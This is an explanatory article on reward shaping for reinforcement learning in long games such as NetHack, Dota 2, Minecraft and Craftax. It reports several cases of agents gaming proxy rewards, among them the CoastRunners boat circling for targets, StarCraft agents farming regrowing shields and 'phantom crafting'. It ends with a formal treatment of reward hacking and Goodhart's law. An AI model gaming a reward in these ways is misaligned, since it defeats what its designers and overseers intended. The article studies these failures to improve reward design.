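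Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, described by the AI and physics research institute IAIFI, uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential. It requires no knowledge of the game, needs only a one-line code change, and sped up learning in grid-worlds and Atari games. Like return redistribution, however, it does little to help an agent new to NetHack find its first reward.

Whether the optimal policies survive depends on what determines the potential. Bahrpeyma works through the cases:

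| What determines the potential, besides the state of the game | What the cancellation argument covers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | The game's optimal policies stay the same |
| The time step | The same, if time counts as part of the state |
| A running summary, such as visit counts, that can be updated from its last value | The same, if the summary counts as part of the state |
| The agent's own network, stored experience or policy | The combined system of game and learner, but not the game alone |
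| The whole history, with no shorter summary | Policies defined over whole histories |
| Information that becomes available only later | Nothing |

Bootstrapped shaping belongs in the fourth row. Bahrpeyma still gives it the highest grade for guarantees because its rewards have the right form. He adds that this grade does not show that the changing estimates converge safely.

Many agents save past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which causes a further difficulty. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the potentials no longer cancel in the sum. Updating both restores the correct form, but the agent then receives a slightly different reward after every update. Bahrpeyma's review contains no theorem on how well a network learns under those conditions.

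A broader approach includes the agent's knowledge in the state. Bahrpeyma describes how Lidayan and colleagues (2025) do this with a Bayes-adaptive model, in which the state combines the game position with everything the agent has learned so far. The value of such a state combines the value of what the agent can still find out with the value it already expects from its position. An added reward is useful if it encourages behaviour that increases either part. This approach covers rewards for exploring, which depend on what the agent has seen before and so cannot be a function of the game state alone.

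Lidayan and colleagues give two guarantees. The first covers agents that train on many tasks to become good at learning new ones. For these agents, an added reward keeps the best learning procedure optimal if and only if that reward comes from a potential over the agent's knowledge. The second covers ordinary training on one task and requires a potential that has an upper limit and never decreases, such as the number of kinds of monster the agent has ever defeated. Once the agent has defeated almost every kind, hardly any added reward is left, and the best policy under the combined reward is nearly optimal for the task. The guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes, and in a game as large as NetHack it could take far longer than training lasts.

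### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to assign a value to a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore allowed the potential to depend on the action as well, with the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). After the intermediate terms cancel, −Φ(s, a) remains, which differs between actions and can change their ranking. To correct for this, the agent must add Φ(s, a) to its value estimates whenever it chooses an action.

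Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way around the restriction to potentials. Their method takes any reward an adviser chooses and trains a second value function, Φ, on the negative of that reward. Once Φ is accurate, Φ(s, a) equals the negative advice plus γΦ(s′, a′), so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the original advice. They claimed that if Φ started at zero, the agent could choose actions by its ordinary estimates and still end up with an optimal policy. This would mean any reward could be added safely, which is hard to reconcile with the converse proved in 1999.

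In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the 2015 proof. The proof subtracted the initial potential, Φ₀, from the agent's estimates at every step. But when the sum starts at step t, the remaining term is Φₜ, the potential at that step. The two are the same only at the first step, so starting Φ at zero doesn't remove the distortion.

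They tested this on a two-by-two grid, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even when the agent explored more. A corrected version, which added the potential Φₜ back when choosing actions, found it. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Its potential became more and more negative for the recommended actions, so adding the latest value back subtracted more than the earlier shaping rewards had given.

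Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the task values and the advice values separately and adds them together when it chooses an action. The weight of the advice falls steadily to zero during training. Good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The agent still found the best route on the small grid when the advice was bad.

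However, they chose how fast the advice faded based on its quality. On the small grid, bad advice faded ten times as fast as good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance, and an agent in a very long game may still need guidance after the advice has faded.

### Long games with very sparse rewards

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested whether several of these methods, which preserve the optimal policy, could improve on a baseline bonus for unfamiliar situations in Montezuma's Revenge. That bonus can help an agent find the game's rare rewards but can also distract it from them.

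One earlier method let the agent keep its bonuses during the game and subtracted them all at the end. The agent never scored a point. Discounting shrinks a penalty at the end, so the penalty must be larger to cancel the bonuses. After 1,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 23,000 times the discounted value of the bonuses. A fixed potential avoids such large penalties because the amount subtracted at the end is never more than the potential of the last state.

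Subtracting each bonus one step after the agent received it worked better, but still gave lower scores than the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training. They never recovered, apparently because the agent still needed the bonus.

The new method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when it would reverse the agent's preferences. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses, and the method applies two rules:

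1. If an action is worse than the current policy in terms of the task reward, the method lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall.
2. If an action is at least as good as the current policy in terms of the task reward, the method raises the bonus, if necessary, until the action is also at least as good overall.

Suppose the current policy has an expected task reward of 0.5 and expected bonuses of 0.2, a total of 0.7. A distracting action offers 0.4 in task reward and 0.5 in bonuses, a total of 0.9. The method subtracts slightly more than 0.2 from the action's bonus, which brings its total just below 0.7. If the action offered only 0.2 in bonuses, its total would be 0.6 and the method would leave the bonus unchanged.

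Unlike potential-based methods, the method thus lets one action lead to more bonuses than another, as long as the difference doesn't change their ranking by task reward. It also never lowers a bonus while the agent rates all actions equally by task reward, so an agent that has yet to find any reward can continue to explore.

All the versions that Forbes and colleagues tested scored higher on average than the plain bonus and significantly higher than PIES. The best version introduced the corrections gradually, because the agent's estimates are poor early in training. It also scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

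The proof that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it. Both assumptions are hard to meet in a game like NetHack. The method also evaluates actions by what the current policy would do next. Picking up a towel looks useless to an agent that has never survived long enough to meet Medusa, so if picking it up takes even a little time, the method could cancel a bonus that would have taught the agent to do it.

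## Intermediate rewards written by hand

Designers often write intermediate rewards from their own knowledge of a game, without the conditions that would guarantee an unchanged best strategy. What can go wrong depends largely on how the agent earns the reward:

- A milestone pays once per game, for example when a NetHack hero first reaches dungeon level 10. The agent can't earn more by repeating itself, but it gets nothing for what it does between one milestone and the next.
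- A repeatable reward pays every time something happens, for example whenever the hero kills a monster. It arrives often, but the agent may farm it, which means causing the same event over and over instead of getting on with the game.
- A penalty takes reward away, for example when the hero loses health. The best an agent can do is avoid every penalty, so there is nothing to farm, but it may avoid them by hardly doing anything.

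### Milestones in Minecraft and Craftax

Minecraft is a game of mining and building in a randomly generated world. Getting one item often requires others, which makes milestones easy to choose. To mine a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe. Making the pickaxe takes iron ingots, which take iron ore and a furnace, and so on back to a log. The agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) earned 1 point for each of 12 items in this sequence, ending with the diamond. Each item counted only once, so an agent that never found a diamond could earn at most 11 points.

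An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but an agent rewarded only for the first of each item gets nothing for the second and third. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a compromise in which the agent earns a reward each time it obtains an item it needs, until it has the required number. The cap also limits the damage from loopholes, since an agent that learned to drop an ingot and pick it up again could collect the reward at most three times.

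Milestones help only if the agent can reach them. In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining project rewarded a Minecraft agent for obtaining the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Diamond tools can take skilled people more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make, and reinforcement learning from scratch could not learn tasks this hard. The researchers therefore trained the agent to imitate people in online videos before using rewards to improve it. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents using general-purpose language models have since gone much further, defeating the game's final boss in about 27 hours with no instruction beyond that goal.

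An agent can sometimes earn a milestone reward without reaching the milestone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour in AI systems, includes a case of "phantom crafting" from Video PreTraining, in which the agent earned the reward for crafting an item without making it. The opposite error also happens. In an earlier Minecraft environment, the episode ended as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes fell to the ground instead of going straight into the agent's inventory, so many successful episodes ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that having people play the game revealed problems like this.

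Craftax, a research game inspired by NetHack, has 67 achievements, and the agent gets a reward the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. The last challenge is a boss on level 8 of the dungeon. According to *The Craftax Benchmark*, one of the game's creators needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time.

In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) measured how far an agent gets before it has learned anything by running an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It often woke up from sleep, placed plants and made a wooden pickaxe. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in about 0.4%. She concluded that 53 of the 67 achievements require some learning first. Once an agent reliably collects wood, for instance, it is much more likely to stumble on something it can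 make from wood. Cornelisse emphasizes this reachability, meaning which new achievements the agent could plausibly hit upon with its current skills.

Despite her count, some of these achievements may have been luck. An event that never occurs in 1,000 episodes may still have a probability of up to about 0.3% per episode, and training involves far more than 1,000 episodes. If episodes lasted 10,000 steps, an achievement with a one in 100,000 chance in any one episode would occur about 20 times in 20 billion steps. But such luck would be unlikely to get an agent through several dungeon levels in a row.

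Cornelisse's agent reached a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum, after training for those 20 billion steps without examples of human play. It learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to level 6. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a long series of skills from milestones, provided that each is within reach of the one before. The agent was still two levels short of the final boss, so its high return did not mean that it was close to winning reliably. In a slower game such as NetHack, at the 500 million steps a day assumed earlier, 20 billion steps would take 40 days on one processor.

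### Farming in StarCraft and Pokémon

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let wounded enemy Protoss units recover so that they could damage them again.

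Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and agents earn a reward of 1 for each point of damage. They earn 150 if they kill the enemy at once, but 650 if they first strip its shields and let them regrow ten times. This is the same flaw as in the bicycle experiment. A potential equal to the negative sum of the enemy's remaining hit points and shield points would fix it, because the agents would then lose 50 each time the shields grew back.

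In Pokémon Red, the player explores towns and caves, catches creatures and trains them to beat a series of gym leaders. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats the first one. Peter Whidden therefore began by rewarding his agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. The software kept shrunken copies of screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

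Rewarding new screens got the agent out of the starting room and into the first town, where it stopped. One part of the town had moving water, flowers and people walking about, and their changing positions kept producing new screens. The agent earned more reward by watching them than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

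Whidden's reward could be farmed even though it rewarded each screen only once, because the game could produce new screens almost without end. A once-only reward is safe from farming only if the number of things that earn it is limited, or if the agent has to make progress to find more of them. Craftax has 67 achievements, and an agent can't get the later ones by staying where it is. In a boat-racing game, an agent could earn points forever by going in circles, because the targets reappeared after each hit.

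### Penalties and passive play

Suppose the reward is 1 for winning a skirmish and −2 for losing one. An agent that wins a fraction p of its skirmishes gets an average reward of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A beginner that wins half its skirmishes averages −0.5 per skirmish, so it learns to stop fighting. It then never gets the practice it needs to win more than two thirds of them.

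*MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, a student project at Stanford University, tested rewards of this kind in a wargame. Agents that were penalized more for setbacks than they were rewarded for successes, or that were penalized for each action, explored less and played passively, and their games often ran out of time. Agents whose rewards followed the game's own rules improved steadily over about 50 generations of self-play.

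In a long game, a small penalty per action can outweigh the reward for winning. A penalty of 0.001 per step adds up to 30 over a NetHack game of 30,000 steps. If winning earned a reward of 1 and the return had no discount, the agent would get a higher return by dying on the first level than by winning.

Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, used penalties more selectively to train language models on household and science tasks described in text. The model chooses its own sub-goals and receives a final reward based on the outcome. Simple rules then subtract from this reward for clear errors, such as a sub-goal involving an absent object, or an action repeated under the same sub-goal with the same result. Diao and colleagues limited the rules to clear errors partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. A model can't increase its reward by collecting these penalties, and it can't avoid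 them by repeating a useless action. It could still wander about without making clear errors, but it would gain nothing.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, has the best-documented set of hand-written rewards. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building, the ancient. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a typical game lasts about 20,000 steps. In April 2019, the program beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, although it supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

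Its rewards included the following:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining a piece of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
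| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second outside an assigned lane | −0.15 | The hero |

The penalty for killing an enemy keeps the agent from being rewarded too much for a kill, which also brings a great deal of gold and experience. The agent loses reward when its hero loses health and regains it when the hero heals, so being hurt and healed repeatedly earns nothing. Health also counts for more when little is left. Losing the last tenth of a hero's health lowers the reward by about 0.44, while losing the first tenth lowers it by about 0.10.

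Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potential functions, but note that the guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing it. A hero that gained 1,000 pieces would get a reward of 6, more than for winning, and heroes gain gold throughout the game.

The main protection against farming was to subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If each of the ten heroes collected 1,000 gold, each would earn 6 − 6 = 0. OpenAI (2018) describes this as a way to stop agents from finding situations in which both teams gain. The subtraction also makes the penalty for dying less likely to cause passive play. When an enemy hero dies, the enemy team's average falls by 0.2, so each of the five heroes on the other side gains 0.2, or 1 in total. Trading one death for another therefore leaves each team's total reward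 unchanged.

Another adjustment multiplied every reward except the win by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn far more gold and experience near the end, so without the adjustment, training would have concentrated on the late game. The adjustment also makes winning more valuable relative to the other rewards as the game goes on. Destroying a barracks would earn 6 at the very start, about 2.2 after 20 minutes and 0.6 after 45 minutes, whereas winning always earns 5. The large rewards for buildings were probably less risky than unlimited rewards for gold, because buildings don't come back and destroying them brings the team closer to the ancient.

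Early in a game, however, the win had almost no influence on what the agent learned. Berner and colleagues describe discounting by its horizon, the playing time over which a reward's weight falls to about 37%. At the 180-second horizon they used for much of their work, a win 20 minutes away keeps less than 0.2% of its weight, so its reward of 5 counts for less than 0.01, about as much as one or two pieces of gold. With a 12-minute horizon, the same win counts for about 0.9. An already skilled agent won more often when the researchers continued to train it with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

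The team rewards created another credit assignment problem, since a hero could earn a reward for something a teammate did. Berner and colleagues controlled how much the heroes shared with a number called team spirit, τ. Each hero received

r = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, that hero keeps the whole reward at τ = 0, while each of the five gets 0.2 at τ = 1. The researchers started with a low τ so that each hero could learn the basics from its own results, then raised it during training because they wanted the team to win.

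They also used the lane penalty to force the agent to try positions it might otherwise have ignored. Dota 2's map has three main routes, called lanes, and at the start of each training game the software assigned heroes to some of them at random. Each minute in the wrong lane reduced the reward by 9 before the adjustment for time, nearly twice the reward for winning. The penalty stopped at a random point in the game, so it didn't punish movement between lanes for the whole game.

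### Training OpenAI Five on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent in a smaller experiment with a reward only for the result. They raised the horizon to one hour so that discounting would not reduce this reward to almost nothing. The agent reached a rating of 155 on a scale where a random player has 0 and a hand-written program has 100. A difference of 8.3 points means the stronger player wins about 80% of games, so the agent was far better than the hand-written program. However, it needed much more experience than an agent with intermediate rewards and played the early part of the game less well.

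OpenAI had found something similar in a one-against-one version of the game. An agent trained on the result alone learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while in the middle of training. It reached a rating of 70, roughly semi-professional level, compared with 90 for the best agent trained with intermediate rewards.

These experiments suggest that OpenAI Five's intermediate rewards mainly saved time and were not strictly necessary for learning to play well. But self-play gave both agents a steady supply of wins, so the result is weak evidence about NetHack.

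### Dense and sparse rewards for language models

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares different rewards for training language models to plan trips, keeping the training data and starting models the same. The task involves a series of searches for flights, hotels and other details, though it is not a game. The finished plan has to satisfy common-sense rules and the traveller's own requirements, such as a budget.

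The study compared four rewards. The dense reward gives partial credit for each rule the plan satisfies, with extra credit for satisfying all of them. The semi-sparse reward gives credit only for satisfying a whole group of rules, and the sparse reward gives credit only if the plan satisfies every rule. The dense-to-sparse reward starts with partial credit and moves to the sparse reward during training. The models differed in size, measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

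| Model size | Success before training with rewards | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from moving from dense to sparse rewards, and that the largest does best with the dense reward alone. The test had 1,000 travel requests, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, and much of the ranking is uncertain. The gap between 62.8% and 57.0% for the largest model is less likely to be due to chance.

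The sparse reward did nearly as well as the best alternative at every size, probably because the models had already learned from successful examples. They succeeded in 7% to 20% of cases before this stage of training, so they had successes to learn from without partial credit. All four rewards came only after the model had finished its plan, so the experiment compares final rewards with different amounts of detail and doesn't test whether earlier rewards would help.

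Training with the dense reward made the largest model worse at a task other than travel planning. Wu and colleagues also gave the models seven sets of factual questions that they could answer by searching Wikipedia. The largest model averaged 41.9% before training with rewards, 36.7% after training with the dense reward, and 42.9% after training with the semi-sparse one. Detailed credit for good travel plans may have taught the model habits that were less useful for other tasks.

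### The cost in expertise and repair

Hand-written rewards depend on people who know the game well. The OpenAI Five team chose its rewards at the start of the project, based on its members' experience of Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterwards. That was possible partly because players already track gold, kills and similar figures to judge how a game is going. The team also wrote fixed rules for buying items and choosing abilities, so the agent did not have to learn those decisions from the rewards.

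One bug gave OpenAI's agent a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which is an achievement. OpenAI found the bug only after a version with it had beaten amateur teams. Good results are therefore weak evidence that every reward is correct, because an agent can learn enough from the correct rewards to play well despite a wrong one.

Other projects needed more fixes. After the StarCraft designers fixed the shield exploit, their agents found a way to break the simulator. Chen and colleagues had to remove several of their Slay the Spire 2 rewards. Dharna and colleagues recommend testing any new reward repeatedly and continuing to distrust it even after extensive tests. Each test takes training time, and a fix can introduce a new loophole.

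Writing rewards by hand for NetHack would take much more work. An expert could easily reward the hero for going deeper, gaining levels and picking up the Amulet, but early preparations for dangers such as Medusa are harder to reward. A reward for picking up a towel would have to apply only once, or the agent could keep dropping the towel and picking it up again. Even then, the agent might carry the towel to Medusa's island without ever learning to wear it as a blindfold. A reward for wearing it would need to apply only near Medusa, since a blindfolded hero is in danger almost everywhere else. The designer would have to work out rules like these for hundreds of items and monsters, and then check how they affect each other.

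## The game's score as a measure of progress

Most games keep score, which gives an agent intermediate rewards. A designer who trains an agent on the score doesn't have to decide how much each item is worth. Researchers had long trained agents on the scores of Atari games, and many who worked on NetHack did the same.

O'Donnell (2003), in *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4*, set out the scoring rules for an earlier version of the game, and Fandom's NetHack wiki gives the same ones. These are the main items:

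| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Killing a monster | 4 times the monster's experience value |
| Identifying a potion, scroll or wand by using it | 10 |
| Each gold piece beyond the starting amount | 1, or 0.9 if the hero dies |
| Each dungeon level below the first, by greatest depth | 50 |
| Each level beyond the 20th | A further 1,000, up to 10,000 in total |
| Ascending | Doubles the total so far |

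A winner also gets points for valuables and for the health of any pet standing next to the hero. Some small awards have little to do with winning, such as 9 points for greasing a squeaky board and 4 for drinking foul water from a sink.

A hero who reaches the bottom of the dungeon at level 45 earns 50 × 44 = 2,200 points for depth and 10,000 for going far beyond level 20, a total of 12,200. Ascending doubles this to 24,400, the lowest possible winning score. Hambro and colleagues put the minimum at 12,200, apparently because they left out the doubling. They also report that some experts try to win with as few points as possible. The wiki records a win with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest number a signed 64-bit counter can hold.

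Hambro and colleagues found an average score of 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 human wins. Depth contributes at most about 25,000 points of that, even after doubling. A few enormous scores may have raised the average, but a typical winner's points still come mostly from what the hero killed and collected.

The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, included seven practice tasks because wins are too rare to learn from. In one, the agent's reward at each step is the increase in its score since the last step. The others reward the agent for reaching the stairs down, reaching them with its pet alongside, eating, collecting gold, uncovering new squares of the map, and finding the Oracle, a character located somewhere on levels 5 to 9. Score covers more of the game than any of the other six. Early on, it comes mainly from killing monsters and reaching new levels, which a beginner has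 to learn to do anyway.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The 2021 public competition also used the score. It ran for 144 days and attracted 483 entrants. Hambro and colleagues, who organised it, ranked entries by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the result. Each submission played 4,096 games in the final phase.

Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300. Its programmers had given it explicit strategies for fighting, exploring and finding food. For instance, it ate fresh corpses when it could and rations otherwise. If it was fainting from hunger, it prayed, unless it had already prayed in the last 500 turns. The learning agents had to discover such rules from experience, and mostly failed.

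Estimates of the gap differ. Hambro and colleagues report that AutoAscend's median was nearly three times that of the best neural entry, while *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the lead at over four times. The two papers probably compare AutoAscend with different agents. RAPH, the winner of the neural track, was a hybrid in which hand-written rules chose what to do and a neural network handled only the fighting. Piterbarg and colleagues treat the third-placed neural entry as the best one that learned entirely from data, and comparing AutoAscend with that lower-scoring agent would make the gap wider.

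Ranking by median also influenced how the entries played. The competition rotated the starting character, and some characters, such as the tourist and the healer, are much weaker than others. A team gained nothing by turning a strong character's 30,000 points into 300,000, because that game was already above the median. It could gain by keeping weak characters alive a little longer, and Hambro and colleagues found that several teams did this by confining their agents to the top of the dungeon. Some entries also quit once they reached a certain score, which saved evaluation time, and the best neural entry quit 46% of its games.

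Staying near the surface was not particularly safe, because food runs out if the hero doesn't explore. Hambro and colleagues think the restriction contributed to the many deaths by starvation.

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the same competition learned to "camp", meaning that they stayed on early levels and killed monsters there. But Hambro and colleagues call this restriction intentional, so at least some of the camping was the teams' decision rather than learned behavior. The Challenge therefore shows that people will camp to win a contest based on score, but it is weaker evidence about what agents learn by themselves.

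Piterbarg and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They trained neural networks to imitate AutoAscend, then trained some of them further with reinforcement learning. One version also learned which of AutoAscend's strategies was in use at each step.

| Agent | Mean score | Mean dungeon level | Mean turns survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, imitation only | 658 | 1.11 | 5,351 |
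| Plain network, with reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 1.07 | 8,712 |
| Network with strategies, imitation only | 931 | 1.09 | 6,983 |
| Network with strategies, with reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 1.09 | 11,435 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 3.10 | 19,586 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores by two thirds or more, and the agents survived far longer, but they went no deeper. The figures for depth and survival come only from the best of six training runs for each network. The agents had also learned from a program that spent most of its time near the surface, so the reward may not be the only reason they stayed there.

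The same results support using score to compare agents that are far apart in skill. AutoAscend scored more, survived longer and went deeper than any of the networks, and Hambro and colleagues regard a high score as a general sign of good play. Score is less reliable among agents of similar skill. The neural agent with the greatest average depth, 1.36, scored 1,318, while another with an average depth of 1.09 scored 1,551. NetHackWiki's *Z-score* also treats score as an unreliable way to rank human players, and describes an alternative that counts only wins. A player gets one point for the first win with a role, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third.

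### Camping and diving

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) argues against using score as a reward. New monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can keep earning points without going deeper, which would risk death. People who want to win, however, often avoid killing monsters, because a more experienced hero meets more dangerous ones. The article concludes that a perfect score-maximising agent would never win, since there would always be more points to collect first.

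That conclusion assumes the agent can play forever and doesn't discount future rewards. If the game has a time limit, the best plan may be to collect points as long as possible and then win just in time for the doubling. With discounting, even endless camping has a limited value, so another strategy may be better.

Collecting points can also help a player win. BotHack, a hand-written program, killed large numbers of black puddings, monsters that can multiply during a fight. This made its hero so strong that the late game became much easier. NetHack's developers later closed this loophole. BotHack's programmer had told it what to do with its strength, but an agent trained on score has no reason to stop killing puddings.

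BotHack also contradicts the article's statement that no non-human agent has ever won. NetHackWiki's *Bot* dates its first win to 25 January 2015. *SWAGGINZZZ*, a page by the makers of another program, describes how that program won in 2,087 turns by predicting the game's random numbers, after a person had played the first six minutes. Ryan and colleagues count these as the only two bot wins before 2020, both on an older version of the game. The language model that won in September 2026 did so on its third attempt, according to Kenny.

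Whether an agent trained on score should camp or dive, meaning rush downwards, depends on several quantities. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose every new level earns 1,000 points, and the hero has a 30% chance of dying on the way to each one. An agent that keeps descending earns on average

1,000 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 2,333 points.

An agent that stays safely in one place and earns 20 points every 100 turns has 10,000 points after 50,000 turns. It passes the diver's average score after about 11,700 turns.

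The real rules make diving through the upper dungeon even less attractive, because a new level there earns only 50 points. At the same risk, the depth bonus would average 117 points, which the camper earns in fewer than 600 turns. Deeper monsters are generally worth more, which offsets some of the difference.

Discounting can reverse the result. The next table assumes that the diver reaches a new level every 100 turns, the camper plays for 50,000 turns, and each turn takes one step.

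| Discount factor | Average value of diving | Value of camping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,730 | about 190 |
| 0.9999 | about 2,260 | about 1,980 |
| 0.99999 | about 2,330 | about 7,870 |
| 1 | about 2,333 | 10,000 |

Some of the experiments in "The NetHack Learning Environment" used a discount factor of 0.999, at which diving is worth about nine times as much as camping. But to keep large rewards from disrupting training, the software converted a reward of r points to tanh(r/100), which can never exceed 1. A 20-point kill then counts for 0.2 and a 1,000-point level for 1, so the level is worth about five kills instead of fifty. With that conversion, camping in the example is worth slightly more than diving even at 0.999, by 1.88 to 1.73. A setting chosen to keep training stable can therefore determine which strategy the agent learns.

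The result also depends on how risky each strategy is. Without discounting, a camper with more than about a 0.85% chance of dying every 100 turns would earn less on average than the diver, no matter how long it played. An agent skilled enough to cut the risk of each descent from 30% to below about 9% would earn more by diving than by camping safely for 50,000 turns.

The length of training can also affect which strategy the agent learns, because the risk changes as it improves. A beginner that dies within 1,000 turns wherever it goes can earn at most 200 points by camping, so it has little to lose by running downstairs. Once it can survive for 12,000 turns on the first level, camping becomes the better choice. With the same reward function, an agent may therefore learn to dive in a short training run but to camp in a longer one.

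Results from different studies fit this pattern. In the first experiments with the score task, agents lived for 500 to 950 turns on average, and most reached an average depth between levels 3 and 6. In the Motif study, which mainly tested rewards derived from a language model, an agent trained on score alone also dived too fast instead of camping. The agents of Piterbarg and colleagues lived about ten times as long as those in the first experiments and hardly left the first level. But the studies differ in much more than survival time, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time to see when agents switch from diving to camping.

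### CoastRunners

The best-known failure of a game's score as a reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player tries to finish ahead of the other boats. The player earns points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, OpenAI researchers included the game in an internal set of racing games for testing learning agents. They used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

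Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a lagoon off the main route where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove in the wrong direction. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

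The reward for hitting a target might have worked on another course. Dharna and colleagues point out that without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles. To check a reward, a designer therefore has to know what the game allows as well as how the reward is defined. People knew that the race was the point of this game, and the designers seem not to have considered that anyone might ignore it.

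Discounting would not have solved the problem. It reduces the value of camping in the NetHack example because camping is slow, but the targets in the lagoon gave the boat points every few seconds, while the end of the race was much further away. A potential based on distance along the course would have removed the incentive, as it would for the circling bicycle.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

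The boat's behaviour is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that fails the reward's purpose. Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave the idea a formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the average return of a policy π under the reward that states what the designer wants, and J_proxy(π) its average return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the agent could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

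J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Game score is a hackable proxy for winning, meaning that some change of policy raises the score but makes the real result worse. Suppose a NetHack agent that wins 1% of its games averages 5,000 points when it loses and 50,000 when it wins, or 5,450 overall. Suppose another agent stays in one place to collect points, never wins, and averages 10,000. Switching from the first policy to the second would raise the average score and lower the win rate.

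Skalse and colleagues showed that almost every proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that an agent can increase its proxy return while lowering its true return. If the agent can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two sums use substantially different weights, some change in behaviour will nearly always raise one and lower the other.

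The definition describes only what could happen. An agent that can't survive the first level may get better at both scoring and winning for a long time before its score starts to rise without more wins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Stronger optimisation then leads the agent to unusual behaviour that the designer didn't consider when choosing the proxy, and a high proxy reward no longer indicates real quality there.

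This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Players who are trying to win NetHack rather than collect points still get more points as they get further, so their scores reflect their progress. Once an agent or a competition team is playing for points, a high score may only mean that it found an efficient way to collect them.

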